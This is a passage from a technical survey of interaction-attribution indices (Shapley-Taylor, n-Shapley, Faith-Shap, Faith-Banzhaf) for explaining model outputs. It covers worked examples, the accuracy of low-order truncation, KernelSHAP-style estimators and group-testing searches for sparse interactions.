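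### Dropping the higher coefficients

The simplest rule sets every share to zero. Each score is then the Möbius coefficient m(S), which measures exactly what S does when everything else is masked. With a deterministic model, these scores have no sampling error.

In the example, the retained coefficients reproduce the output on every coalition except the full input, which is the input being explained. Features 3 and 4 get no credit, although masking either one lowers the output from 14 to 2.

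Dropping the higher-order coefficients satisfies linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom but not efficiency, and the sum of the dropped coefficients can be positive or negative. In a majority vote of three features, v is 1 if at least two are visible and 0 otherwise. Each pair has a coefficient of 1 and the three-way coefficient is −2, so truncating after pairs gives an explanation that adds up to 3, while the output is 1.

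Reporting the remainder as a separate number, 12 in the example and −2 for the vote, partly fixes this. It takes only one more evaluation, of the full input, and leaves the other scores exact. The remainder shows how much the explanation leaves out but not which features are responsible, which is the main thing missing for a user who wants to know why the output is 14.

### Shapley-Taylor: everything left over goes to the top order

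Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, keep the Möbius coefficients below order k and spread each larger interaction equally over its subsets of size k:

$$\mathrm{ST}_k(S) = \begin{cases} m(S) & |S| < k,\\[4pt] \displaystyle\sum_{T\supseteq S} \binom{|T|}{k}^{-1} m(T) & |S| = k.\end{cases}$$

The conference version (Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal, 2020) lists the authors in a different order, so some later papers cite the index under Sundararajan's name.

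At order 2, the four-way interaction of 12 is split equally among its six pairs, so each gets 2. Adding this to the pair {1,2}'s own coefficient of −2 gives −2 + 2 = 0. The single features keep their coefficients of 4, 0, 0 and 0.

Averaging over random orders gives the same result. We unmask the features one at a time in a random order and credit each pair with its joint effect given the features that came before both of them. Features 3 and 4 have a joint effect of 12 if 1 and 2 are already visible, and zero otherwise. They are the last two in one sixth of the orders, so their average joint effect is 2.

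The name comes from the Taylor series, which describes a function by its derivatives at one point plus a remainder. If every player is visible with probability x, the expected output is a function of x. Its derivatives at x = 0 give the Möbius coefficients below order k, and the remainder at x = 1 gives the top-order scores.

Shapley-Taylor also requires the interaction distribution axiom, under which a pure interaction must not contribute to any of its proper subsets smaller than k. Together with the other axioms, this leaves only one rule. If a pure interaction has a set T of more than k members, the dummy axiom limits its contributions to subsets of T, and interaction distribution rules out those smaller than k. Only the subsets of size k remain. Their shares must be equal by symmetry and add up to 1 by efficiency. Dropping the higher coefficients satisfies every axiom in this argument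 except efficiency, and requiring efficiency as well gives Shapley-Taylor.

Formulas for the Shapley-Taylor index are worth checking before use. *TT-FSI* (2026), a paper on computing Faith-Shap scores, gives it the weights of the Shapley interaction index. With those weights, the pairs in the example would get 2 and 4 instead of 0 and 2.

*Faith-Shap* objects that the rule favours the top order too much. In its main example, a worker alone produces nothing, but in a team each worker contributes 1 unit and each pair loses p units through friction. With 11 workers and p = 0.2, the full team also produces nothing, because its 55 pairs lose all 11 units. Shapley-Taylor gives each worker zero because a lone worker produces zero, and efficiency and symmetry then force every pair score to zero as well, although a team of five or six produces 3 units. Faith-Shap gives each worker 0.95 and each pair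 −0.191, which predicts about 2.8 units for a team of that size.

In a second example from the same paper, an unusual starting point reverses the sign of the pair scores. The 11 members of a family build wind turbines, and the cost per turbine falls as they build more. One member alone pays nothing, because the family already owns a turbine. This makes the single scores high, at 3 each. They add up to 33, but the total revenue is about 17, so the scores of the 55 pairs must add up to about −16, or −0.29 each. Faith-Shap gives each pair +0.07, which is consistent with the falling costs.

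The best defence of Shapley-Taylor is that its single scores measure what each feature does on its own, so a worker who produces nothing alone should score zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn comment that the emphasis on the top order can help or hurt, depending on what the explanation is for. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that the top-order scores mix interactions of different sizes, and that a higher k reduces the mixing but makes the explanation longer. In text, though, the single scores describe the model's output when every word but one is masked, and few people care about that input.

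### n-Shapley values: the inversion formula stopped early

The Bernoulli formula in the previous section recovers Möbius coefficients from a complete list of Shapley interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, define scores that stop this formula at a chosen order. The n in "n-Shapley" is that order, written k here:

$$\Phi_k(S) = \sum_{T\supseteq S,\ |T|\le k} B(|T|-|S|)\; I_{\mathrm{Sh}}(T).$$

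The top-order scores are then the ordinary Shapley interactions, and the lower-order scores are corrected so that all the scores add up to the output. *TT-FSI* lists this index as k-SII. At order 2, a single feature's score is its Shapley value minus half the sum of its pair scores. Feature 1 gets 6 − ½(2 + 4 + 4) = 1. All the scores together are the coefficients of the rebuilt game in the previous section.

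Bordt and von Luxburg also give a formula that starts directly from the Möbius coefficients, but it contains an error. The correct share of a t-way interaction for a subset of size s is

$$w(s,t) = \sum_{j=0}^{k-s}\binom{t-s}{j}\frac{B(j)}{t-s-j+1}.$$

The paper has k − s instead of t − s in the binomial coefficient. In the example, this would give single scores of 5, 1, 1 and 1 and a total of 30. The paper's recursive definition gives the correct scores, and the two formulas agree at order 1.

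The main attraction of n-Shapley values is that they form a sequence from the Shapley values at order 1 to the Möbius coefficients at full order. Bordt and von Luxburg use this to show how much a model relies on large interactions. For each feature, they draw a bar made up of its own score and an equal share of every interaction it takes part in, which add up to its Shapley value. They also point out that a feature's Shapley value depends on the values of the other features because it includes its interactions with them. With common choices of v, the feature's own score at full order depends only on its own value.

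Dhamdhere and colleagues had already raised an objection that applies to these scores at order 2. In the model x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃ with binary inputs, they expect each feature to get 1 and each pair to get c/3. The Shapley interaction of each pair is c/2 instead, and subtracting half of its pair scores from each feature's Shapley value can make the single-feature scores negative. They give the single-feature score as 1 − c/3, which is negative above c = 3, but their own definition leads to 1 + c/3 − c/2 = 1 − c/6. The objection still holds, but the scores turn negative only above c = 6.

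The larger the interaction, the more of the explanation consists of positive and negative values that cancel. For a pure interaction of value 1 among ten features, n-Shapley at order 2 gives +1/9 to each of the 45 pairs and −0.4 to each feature, so the pairs add up to 5 and the features to −4. With 100 features, these sums would be 50 and −49.

The value c/2 is arguably not inflated if the aim is to describe a pair's average joint effect. In the three-feature model, that effect is zero when the third feature is masked and c when it is visible, and the Shapley average weights both contexts equally. Giving the masked context twice the weight of the visible one yields c/3 instead. This argument applies only to the pair scores. The negative single scores are corrections that make the scores add up to the correct total, and anyone who reads one as a feature's effect will be misled.

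A majority vote is harder for any average to summarize. Dhamdhere and colleagues find it unexpected that every pairwise Shapley interaction in a majority vote is zero. With three voters, the joint effect of a pair is +1 when the third is masked and −1 when the third is visible, so the average is zero. At order 2, n-Shapley assigns 1/3 to each voter and 0 to each pair, as if the votes simply added up, whereas Shapley-Taylor assigns 1/3 to each pair and 0 to each voter.

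### Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf: the best fit of order k

*Faith-Shap* treats the explanation as a simpler function that should predict v on every coalition. Its scores e(T) minimise the weighted squared error

$$\sum_{S\subseteq N}\mu(S)\Bigl(v(S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S,\ |T|\le k} e(T)\Bigr)^2 .$$

The weights μ determine which coalitions matter most. For the Faith-Shap index they are

$$\mu(S)\propto \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)},$$

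with infinite weight on the empty and the full coalition, so that the fit has to be exact on both. With four players, a coalition of one or three counts twice as much as a coalition of two. At order 1 this regression gives the Shapley values. Faith-Banzhaf weights all coalitions equally, and at order 1 its feature scores are the Banzhaf values.

Both have the general form given earlier. The shares that a t-way interaction gives to each of its subsets of size s are

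$$w_{\mathrm{FS}}(s,t) = (-1)^{k-s}\,\frac{s\binom{k}{s}\binom{t-1}{k}}{(k+s)\binom{t+k-1}{k+s}},$$

$$w_{\mathrm{FB}}(s,t) = \frac{(-1)^{k-s}}{2^{t-s}}\binom{t-s-1}{k-s}.$$

Thies and colleagues give an equivalent formula for Faith-Shap and use it to compute scores from tree-based surrogates. For the four-way interaction at order 2, the Faith-Shap share of each pair is 6/20 = 0.3, and the share of each feature is −6/30 = −0.2. Multiplying these by 12 gives the 3.6 and −2.4 in the first table. For three-way interactions, the shares are 1/2 and −1/6, the same as for n-Shapley, so at order 2 the two indices differ only if the model has interactions among four or more features. The majority vote of three therefore looks additive under Faith-Shap too.

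For Faith-Banzhaf, the best fit of order k keeps only the Fourier terms up to order k, because the parity functions are orthonormal under equal weights. Rewriting that shortened sum in Möbius form gives the shares above and the constant of 2.25.

The next table compares the fits by their errors on the example, where each error is the rebuilt value minus the true one. The error here depends only on how many features are visible. The last column gives faithfulness, or R², the share of the variance of v over random masks that the explanation reproduces.

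| Definition | None | One | Two | Three | All four | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the rest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −12 | 0.25 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0 | +2 | +6 | 0 | 0.12 |
| n-Shapley | 0 | −3 | −2 | +3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | −2.4 | −1.2 | +3.6 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | +2.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 | +2.25 | −3.75 | 0.76 |

Shapley-Taylor predicts the other coalitions worse than dropping the 12 does. It corrects its prediction for the full input by raising every pair by 2, but each coalition of three contains three pairs, so its predictions for those coalitions are 6 too high. Faith-Banzhaf has the highest R² by construction, because R² weights all masks equally. With the weights that define Faith-Shap, the total squared error is 19.8 for Faith-Shap, 21 for n-Shapley and 39 for Shapley-Taylor.

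The axiomatic argument for this definition is that faithfulness replaces the less intuitive requirements of the other indices. *Faith-Shap* proves that among all indices defined by such a regression, exactly one satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency. Efficiency forces the weights on the empty and full coalitions to be infinite. Faith-Banzhaf replaces efficiency with the rule that when two features are merged into one player, the merged player's top-order scores are the sums of the scores of its parts. In the example, {1,3} and {1,4} each have a score of 3, so merging features 3 and 4 gives a score of 6 for the pair of feature 1 and the merged player.

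Critics of n-Shapley can raise the same objection here. Feature 3 never lowers the output, yet Faith-Shap gives it a score of −2.4. Taken literally, the explanation gives an output of −2.4 when only feature 3 is visible, while the true value is 0. The reply is that these scores make sense only together, because they are regression coefficients. A lower single score allows higher pair scores, which helps to reproduce the jump to 14. The corrections are also smaller than under n-Shapley. For the pure ten-way interaction of 1, the Faith-Shap pair scores add up to about 2.5 and the single scores to about −1.5. The sum over pairs stays below 3 however many features interact.

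Faith-Banzhaf also fails to reproduce the output being explained, giving 10.25 instead of 14. That error is acceptable for predicting how the model behaves under random masking, but not for dividing up a single prediction. For long inputs, Faith-Banzhaf also emphasizes half-masked inputs, as the Banzhaf index does.

*Faith-Shap* also reports that its scores take fewer evaluations to estimate. On movie reviews of 15 words, estimating pair scores to a mean squared error below 0.001 took about 890 evaluations for Faith-Shap, 2,780 for Shapley-Taylor and 3,960 for Shapley interactions. On bank marketing data with 17 columns, the numbers were about 890, 7,370 and 10,420. But the Faith-Shap estimates came from a regression with a penalty that favours sparse solutions, and the others came from sampling random orders. The experiment therefore compares estimators as well as definitions, so it can't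 show that Faith-Shap inherently needs fewer evaluations.

### Where the pair scores differ

Every pair score at order 2 is an average of the pair's joint effect over contexts, but the definitions weight the contexts differently. The joint effect of features 1 and 2 is −2 when at most one of the other two features is visible and +10 when both are.

| Definition | Neither visible | One visible | Both visible | Score for {1,2} |
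|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the rest | 100% | 0% | 0% | −2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 50% | 33% | 17% | 0 |
| n-Shapley | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2 |
| Faith-Shap | 30% | 40% | 30% | 1.6 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 25% | 50% | 25% | 1 |

The score's sign flips as more weight goes to contexts where both other features are visible. Shapley-Taylor gives more weight to inputs with few visible features, and the Faith indices give more to inputs with about half their features visible. A single score cannot show that the effect itself changes sign between contexts.

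Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, prove that at order 2, a feature's own score plus half of its pair scores equals its Shapley value under Shapley-Taylor, n-Shapley and Faith-Shap. In the example, feature 1 gets 4 + ½(0 + 2 + 2), 1 + ½(2 + 4 + 4) and 1.6 + ½(1.6 + 3.6 + 3.6), which all equal 6. The same sum under Faith-Banzhaf gives its Banzhaf value of 4.5. The three efficient definitions therefore give each feature the same total credit but divide it differently between the feature itself and its interactions.

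### What changes when the permitted order rises

A score from a truncated explanation can change when the explanation is allowed to include larger interactions, even though the model and the evaluations stay the same.

| Permitted order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 2, Shapley-Taylor | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 2, n-Shapley | 2 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 2, Faith-Shap | 2 | −2.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
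| Pair {1,2}, Shapley-Taylor | – | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Pair {1,2}, n-Shapley | – | 2 | −4 | −2 |
| Pair {1,2}, Faith-Shap | – | 1.6 | −4.4 | −2 |

Under Shapley-Taylor, a set's score changes only once as the permitted order increases. This happens when the set is no longer at the top order, and the score then stays at the Möbius coefficient. This stability helps someone who extends an explanation step by step. Under n-Shapley and Faith-Shap, the score of the pair {1,2} goes from clearly positive to strongly negative and then settles at −2. Scores computed with different permitted orders are therefore not comparable, and a reported score should come with both the index and the order.

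The definitions agree when v has no interactions above the cutoff order, because there are then no higher-order effects to distribute among the lower-order terms. Published examples from text often involve effects that are plausibly pairwise, so they provide little evidence about which definition is better. For example, *Faith-Shap* reports a score of +0.818 for "Never forgot" in a positive movie review, and Dhamdhere and colleagues find a large Shapley-Taylor interaction for the negation in "won't be disappointed".

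Bordt and von Luxburg prove the agreement for models that are sums of terms with at most k features each, provided that v replaces masked features without regard to their correlation with the visible ones. If v takes the correlation into account, the features must also be independent. For example, take f(x) = x₁ + x₂ with jointly normal inputs that have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, a v that accounts for the correlation gives v({1}) = 1.5, v({2}) = 3 and v({1,2}) = 3, so the pair has a Möbius coefficient of −1.5 even though the model only adds its inputs. Cutting this explanation at order 1 would drop or redistribute an interaction that comes entirely from the choice of v.

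## When a low-order cut is accurate

The usual argument for truncation is that a model's output depends mostly on single features and small groups, so a function with only low-order terms can predict it. If that function predicts the output well on randomly masked inputs, the argument goes, its scores describe how the model combines features. The argument assumes that the value function has little weight on high-order terms, that random masks are the right test, and that a good fit identifies the correct interactions. Each assumption can fail even if the other two hold.

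### The variance a cut keeps

Under uniformly random masks, the best fit of order k is Faith-Banzhaf, which keeps the Fourier terms up to order k. Its faithfulness is therefore the share of the variance that those terms carry:

$$R^2_k = \frac{\sum_{1\le |S|\le k} F(S)^2}{\sum_{|S|\ge 1} F(S)^2}.$$

A pure AND of t features is 1 when all t are visible and 0 otherwise. Its only nonzero Möbius coefficient belongs to the full set of t, but its Fourier coefficients all have the same size, 1/2^t, for every subset of the t features. The share of variance at each order is therefore just the share of subsets of that size:

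$$R^2_k = \frac{1}{2^t-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\binom{t}{j}.$$

| Features in the AND | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 43% | 86% | 100% |
| 4 | 27% | 67% | 93% |
| 6 | 10% | 33% | 65% |
| 10 | 1% | 5% | 17% |

A cut at pairs keeps most of the variance of a three-way AND but almost none of the variance of a ten-way AND. For a parity function on t features, all the variance is at order t, so a cut at order k keeps none of it unless k is at least t. Low-order cuts work better on the four-feature example. Cuts at orders 1, 2 and 3 keep 52%, 76% and 95% of its variance, although its largest Möbius coefficient is at order 4.

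A game is k-additive, meaning it has no nonzero Möbius coefficients above order k, exactly when R² reaches 1 at order k. A cut at k then loses nothing. Real models are at best approximately k-additive, so it matters how one measures what the cut leaves out.

### How much weight models carry at each order

Suppose a classifier reads twelve words, and each additional visible word halves the classifier's remaining distance from full confidence, so that v(S) = 1 − 1/2^|S|. Single words and pairs account for 85% of the variance over random masks but only 17% of the total absolute size of the Möbius coefficients, because the function has thousands of small higher-order coefficients that largely cancel. A function can therefore have little of its Fourier weight at high order but most of its Möbius weight there.

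Bordt and von Luxburg measured the Möbius version. Their average degree of interaction is the mean order of the coefficients, weighted by absolute size:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_S |S|\,|m_x(S)|\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_S |m_x(S)|\right]},$$

where the average runs over the inputs x. The four-feature example scores 56/18, or about 3.1, and the twelve-word classifier scores 4.0. They compared four kinds of classifier on four small tables and evaluated every coalition, which for the ten features of their income data means 1,024 coalitions per prediction. A random forest relied on very high degrees of interaction. So did a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a case by looking up similar cases, although it tended to be less accurate than a model with no interactions at all. A high degree of interaction is therefore no sign of a better model.

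This work's measurements suggest that high-order interactions are non-negligible in explanations of single predictions, at least for forests and nearest neighbours. However, *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier, 2025) cites it as evidence that such interactions barely exist.

Noise could inflate such measurements, because each evaluation averages the model over sampled replacement values. Bordt and von Luxburg checked this for the nearest-neighbour classifier on a second data set. With 500 samples per evaluation, spurious interactions of orders 4 and 5 appeared. With 5,000 samples, the overall picture was almost the same as with all 133,549 training rows, though many small individual coefficients were still imprecise. They also tested checkerboard functions, which contain a single interaction of known order, and could estimate a three-way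 interaction precisely. A seven-way interaction was easy to detect, but estimating its size would have taken too many samples to be practical.

The order of a neural network's interactions depends on how long the network has been trained. According to *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024), a network with random weights has most of its interaction strength at medium orders, as expected, since most subsets are of medium size. The first phase of training removes the medium and high orders and leaves mainly low-order interactions. In the second phase, the network gradually learns interactions of higher order. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning Over-Fitted Features* (2024) reports that the second phase coincides with a growing gap between training and test loss, the usual sign of overfitting. In *Revisiting Generalization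 Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025), interaction strength falls with order at the end of normal training, but continued training towards overfitting moves most of it back to medium orders.

If this pattern holds generally, low-order cuts suit well-trained networks better than overfitted ones, and truncation tends to hide overfitting. The 2024 work on the two phases found that high-order interactions usually generalize less well than low-order ones, so truncating an explanation discards the part most likely to reflect memorized training data.

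A function can be sparse without being low-order. Butler and colleagues observe that few interactions have much influence on a language model's output, but those few may each involve many features. A ten-way AND has a single nonzero Möbius coefficient, but a pairwise fit captures only 5% of its variance.

For long prompts, where measuring every coefficient is impossible, there is a cheaper check, known as noise stability in the study of Boolean functions. We draw a random mask, then make a second one that keeps each player's state with probability 1/2 and otherwise sets it by a coin flip. A parity function on j players has a correlation of 1/2^j between the two masks, so the correlation c of the model's outputs is

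$$c = \sum_{j\ge 1} \frac{W_j}{2^j},$$

where W_j is the share of the variance at order j. A purely additive model gives c = 0.5. In general, orders 1 and 2 together hold at least (c − 1/8)/(3/8) of the variance. For the four-feature example, c is about 0.35, which guarantees 60%, and the true share is 76%. With 2,000 pairs of masks, or 4,000 evaluations, the standard error of c is about 0.02, whether the input has 20 words or 2,000. The estimate is unreliable if most of the variance comes from rare, extreme outputs, as it does for a large AND.

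### Whether random masks are the right test

Uniform random masks hide about half of the features, so an interaction among many features is almost never active. Suppose a model has twenty features. Ten of them add 0.1 each, and the other ten add 1 together, but only when all ten are visible. The ten-way interaction supplies half of the full output of 2, but it is active in only one of 1,024 random masks, so it contributes little variance. The best additive fit therefore has an R² of 0.96, yet it predicts about 1.01 for the full input.

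If each feature instead stays visible with probability p, the same derivation gives a pure AND the shares

$$R^2_k = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\binom{t}{j} r^j}{(1+r)^t-1}, \qquad r=\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

| Chance that a feature is visible | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 5% | 17% |
| 70% | 12% | 36% | 64% |
| 90% | 59% | 89% | 98% |

The table is for an AND of ten features. When most features are visible, usually only one or two members of the AND are missing, and low-order terms can describe this case well. A pairwise cut therefore works on this function when inputs are lightly masked but fails when half the features are masked. Each row is a separate fit, so scores from a fit with 90% of features visible don't predict accuracy when only a few features remain.

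The masks should therefore match the intended use. Someone who wants to know which words to delete from an otherwise intact prompt should test on lightly masked prompts. Uniform masks make sense when no context is special, but they replace about half the words with placeholders on average, and the model may behave differently on such text than on normal inputs. Whichever masks are used, reporting the error on the full input alongside R² is worthwhile, because the explanation is supposed to account for the model's output on that input.

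### A good fit with the wrong interactions

A pairwise fit to a four-way AND reaches an R² of 0.67, although no pair has any effect on its own. With z_i equal to 1 if feature i is visible and 0 otherwise, the fit is

$$\hat v = \frac{3}{16} - \frac14\sum_i z_i + \frac14\sum_{i<j} z_i z_j.$$

In this formula, each of the four features lowers the output and each of the six pairs raises it. The model has none of these ten effects, since its output is zero unless all four features are visible. The coefficients result from approximating a four-way interaction using only single features and pairs.

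A different model could have exactly these coefficients and no higher-order interactions. The two models' pairwise explanations would be identical, and only R² would differ, at 0.67 for the original model and 1 for the other. When R² is well below 1, the pair scores alone can't show whether the model contains those pairwise interactions.

Measuring a pair's joint effect in a few different contexts, including the nearly complete input, can expose a larger interaction behind the pair score. Each context takes four more evaluations. In a 2-additive game, the joint effect of a pair is the same in every context. In the four-way AND, the joint effect of features 1 and 2 is 1 when features 3 and 4 are both visible and 0 otherwise. If the effect is constant across the measured contexts, the pair score is probably sound.

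### Truncation as a way to estimate Shapley values

A truncated surrogate can also help to estimate ordinary Shapley values, one per feature, from fewer evaluations. The surrogate doesn't have to be faithful for that purpose. In the four-feature example, the additive function whose scores are the exact Shapley values (6, 2, 3 and 3) has an R² of −1.6 over random masks, which is far worse than always predicting the average output.

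KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, evaluates the model on sampled coalitions and fits an additive (order-1) function to the results by weighted least squares. If the sample includes every coalition, the coefficients are the Shapley values. Otherwise, interactions that the additive function can't represent act like noise in the regression. Adding interaction terms to the fit can remove some of that noise.

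The k_ADD-SHAP method of Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch (2023) fits a Choquet integral, which generalizes the weighted sum and has the Shapley interactions as its parameters, and sets all interactions above order k to zero. They describe it as weighting all coalitions equally except the empty and the full one. Equal weights cause a small bias. For a pure three-way interaction of 1 among four players, a fit of order 1 or 2 gives each member 0.3125 instead of 1/3 and the uninvolved player 0.0625 instead of 0, even when every coalition is evaluated.

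Their own method, SVAk_ADD, changes the weights. It has four steps:

1. Evaluate the model with everything masked and with everything visible. These two values fix the sum of the scores.
2. Evaluate all coalitions of size 1, 2, n − 2 and n − 1, then sample the others without replacement. A coalition of size a has weight 1/C(n−2, a−1), and the sampling probabilities are proportional to these weights.
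3. Find the Shapley interactions up to order k that best reproduce the evaluations under those weights. At order 2, each player contributes half of its score if visible and minus half if masked. Each pair contributes a sixth of its score if both or neither of its players are visible, and minus a third if only one is.
4. Report the order-1 scores as the estimated Shapley values.

Pelegrina and colleagues prove that, for k = 1, 2 and 3, this method gives the exact Shapley values when the sample includes every coalition, even if the game is far from k-additive. They give no guarantee for smaller samples.

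The tests used games with 9 to 14 players, small enough to compute the true values exhaustively. The games included feature importance for random forests on Titanic passenger data (11 features) and wine data (13), single predictions on census data (14) and on ImageNet pictures divided into 14 regions, and shared information among the columns of unlabelled tables. On most data sets, orders 3 and 4 approached the true values much faster than orders 1 and 2, but needed more evaluations to get started. With 14 players, order 3 has 469 interaction scores to fit, compared with 105 at order 2. At order 3, the method clearly led on the census and ImageNet games once the budget was large enough. KernelSHAP did better on the Titanic and breast cancer data until the budget grew.

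*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) uses a simpler form of the same idea. The user chooses which interactions to include, such as all pairs or half of the triples. PolySHAP samples coalitions, with every coalition size equally likely, and fits an ordinary polynomial in the mask variables z_i. It then divides each fitted interaction equally among its members, which gives the Shapley values of the polynomial. If every coalition is evaluated, these are also the exact Shapley values of the model, whichever interactions the user chose. If the fit includes all interactions up to order k, the fitted scores are the Faith-Shap scores of that order, so the same regression can supply both a truncated explanation and Shapley value estimates. The paper also extends the exactness result of SVAk_ADD to every order.

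### Why paired sampling makes pair terms unnecessary

Many KernelSHAP implementations sample coalitions in complementary pairs, so for each coalition S they also evaluate the model with exactly the players in S masked. This improves accuracy considerably. According to Fumagalli and colleagues, Mayer and Wüthrich showed in 2025 that KernelSHAP with paired samples recovers the exact Shapley values of any game with interactions of order at most 2. *PolySHAP* generalizes this by showing that, for any game, paired KernelSHAP gives exactly the same estimates as a fit that includes all pairwise interactions, provided the sample is large enough to determine that fit.

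Any function of the mask is the sum of an odd part, made up of its odd-order Fourier terms, and an even part, made up of its even-order terms. Swapping visible and masked players changes the sign of the odd part and leaves the even part unchanged. The even part has no effect on Shapley values, because if we unmask the players in some order and then in the reverse order, each player's credits from the even part cancel.

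With paired samples, the squared error also splits into one sum for the odd part and another for the even part, so the two parts can be fitted separately. Pair terms extend only the even part, so adding them doesn't change the estimated Shapley values. Without pairing, adding pair terms can distort these estimates if the sample is unbalanced by chance.

Fumagalli and colleagues observed in experiments that paired fits of orders 3 and 4 give the same Shapley values. They conjecture that this holds for every odd order and the next even one. The symmetry argument also covers those cases if the samples uniquely determine the odd part of the fit.

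It also offers a likely explanation for the weak results of order 2 in SVAk_ADD. The coalitions that the method always evaluates, of sizes 1, 2, n − 2 and n − 1, already form complementary pairs, so pair terms have little left to correct in the Shapley estimates. Pelegrina and colleagues conclude that interactions up to order 2 are not enough to model how features act together, but their experiments show only that triples help to estimate Shapley values, not that a pairwise explanation would be unfaithful.

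Pairing doesn't provide the pair scores themselves. A pairwise explanation still requires enough evaluations to fit all the pairs.

### What higher orders gain in practice

Fumagalli and colleagues compared methods on 15 games with 8 to 101 players, using 30 inputs per game and at most 20,000 evaluations each. They computed the true values for the image and text games exhaustively, which limited those games to 16 players. The larger games used tree-based models on tabular data, for which a specialized algorithm gives exact Shapley values. The next table shows mean squared errors with paired samples for seven of the games. The games' outputs have different scales, so only errors in the same row are comparable.

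| Game | Players | KernelSHAP | Order-3 fit | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 8 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Image, vision transformer | 9 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Census income | 14 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | 14 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Real estate | 15 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
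| Health survey | 79 | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | – | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Crime rates | 101 | 0.57 | – | 0.60 |

The last column shows RegressionMSR, which fits a gradient-boosted tree model to the evaluations and then corrects for the model's errors. Order 3 reduces the error by a factor of about 60 to 1,900 on the three small tables, but by only about a quarter or less on the image and text games. So for Shapley values, the random forests on the small tables behave almost like games of order 4 or lower. This is compatible with the high degrees of interaction that Bordt and von Luxburg found in a forest, since many small Möbius coefficients can add up to a function that low-order terms approximate well. The two studies also mask features differently.

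The only language model in these experiments is DistilBERT, a small model that read 14-token excerpts. Its results give little reason to expect that triples are enough for text. With unpaired samples, the error fell from 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ at order 1 to 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ at order 2, rose slightly at order 3 and jumped to 3.5 × 10⁻³ at order 4. The order-4 fit has 1,470 coefficients, and a regression with that many easily overfits its sample.

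The same problem occurs at order 2 on the health survey. Its 79 features and 3,081 pairs give 3,160 unknowns, and the reported budget was 3,174 evaluations. With unpaired samples, including all pairs raised the error from 0.012 to 0.24, whereas including half of them lowered it to 0.005. This result contradicts the claim in *PolySHAP* that adding any number of interactions is an improvement.

A set of 101 features contains 166,650 triples, so a full order-3 fit would need more than eight times the largest budget in the study. Fumagalli and colleagues could include only a small selection of triples in games with 60 or more players, and the gains were modest.

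Pelegrina and colleagues suggest choosing the order by fitting several orders to the same evaluations and stopping where the fit no longer improves much. But the fit to those evaluations never gets worse as the order rises, and it becomes perfect once there are as many independent unknowns as evaluations. It is safer to hold some evaluations out of the regression and pick the order that predicts them best. For the health survey, the error on held-out evaluations would probably have shown that the full set of pairs was too large for the budget.

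## Searching for a few large interactions of any order

Truncating at order k keeps all interactions among k or fewer features and drops or redistributes the rest, regardless of strength. The main alternative is to limit the number of interactions instead of their order. This approach assumes sparsity, meaning that a few dozen or a few hundred coefficients account for most of the output, and searches for them without listing all the candidates.

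It might be possible to find a few large interactions without testing every set of players. There are about 8 × 10¹² sets of five among 1,000 players, but 43 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of them. Finding a hundred such sets should therefore take thousands of answers rather than trillions. However, all the interactions affect the output at once, so the masks have to be designed to separate them.

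### Pooled tests for Möbius coefficients

Dorfman noticed that pooling soldiers' blood samples reduces the number of syphilis tests needed, since a negative result clears everyone in the pool. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang and colleagues apply this idea, known as group testing, to Möbius coefficients. Masking a group of players removes an interaction from the output if at least one of its members is in the group.

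To separate several interactions, one version of the method switches a few players on and off in all combinations and keeps the rest visible. This gives a small game whose Möbius coefficients are sums, or bins. Each bin adds up all the interactions that have the same overlap with the switched players. In the four-feature example, where m({1}) = 4, m({1,2}) = −2 and m({1,2,3,4}) = 12, two choices of switched players give these bins:

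| Switched players | Overlap | Interactions in the bin | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | {1} | {1} | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | {1,2} | {1,2} and {1,2,3,4} | 10 |
| 1 and 3 | {1} | {1} and {1,2} | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | {1,3} | {1,2,3,4} | 12 |

The last bin contains a single interaction. To identify it, we repeat the measurement with one more player masked. Masking either player 2 or player 4 brings the sum to zero, so the interaction must be {1,2,3,4}. We can then subtract its value, 12, from the bin that sums to 10, which leaves −2 for {1,2}. Using one solved bin to solve another is called peeling.

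The method saves no evaluations with four players, but the number it needs grows slowly as players are added. For n players and K nonzero coefficients at random positions, it needs on the order of K·n evaluations. If no interaction has more than t members, and t is small compared with n, this falls to the order of K·t·log n.

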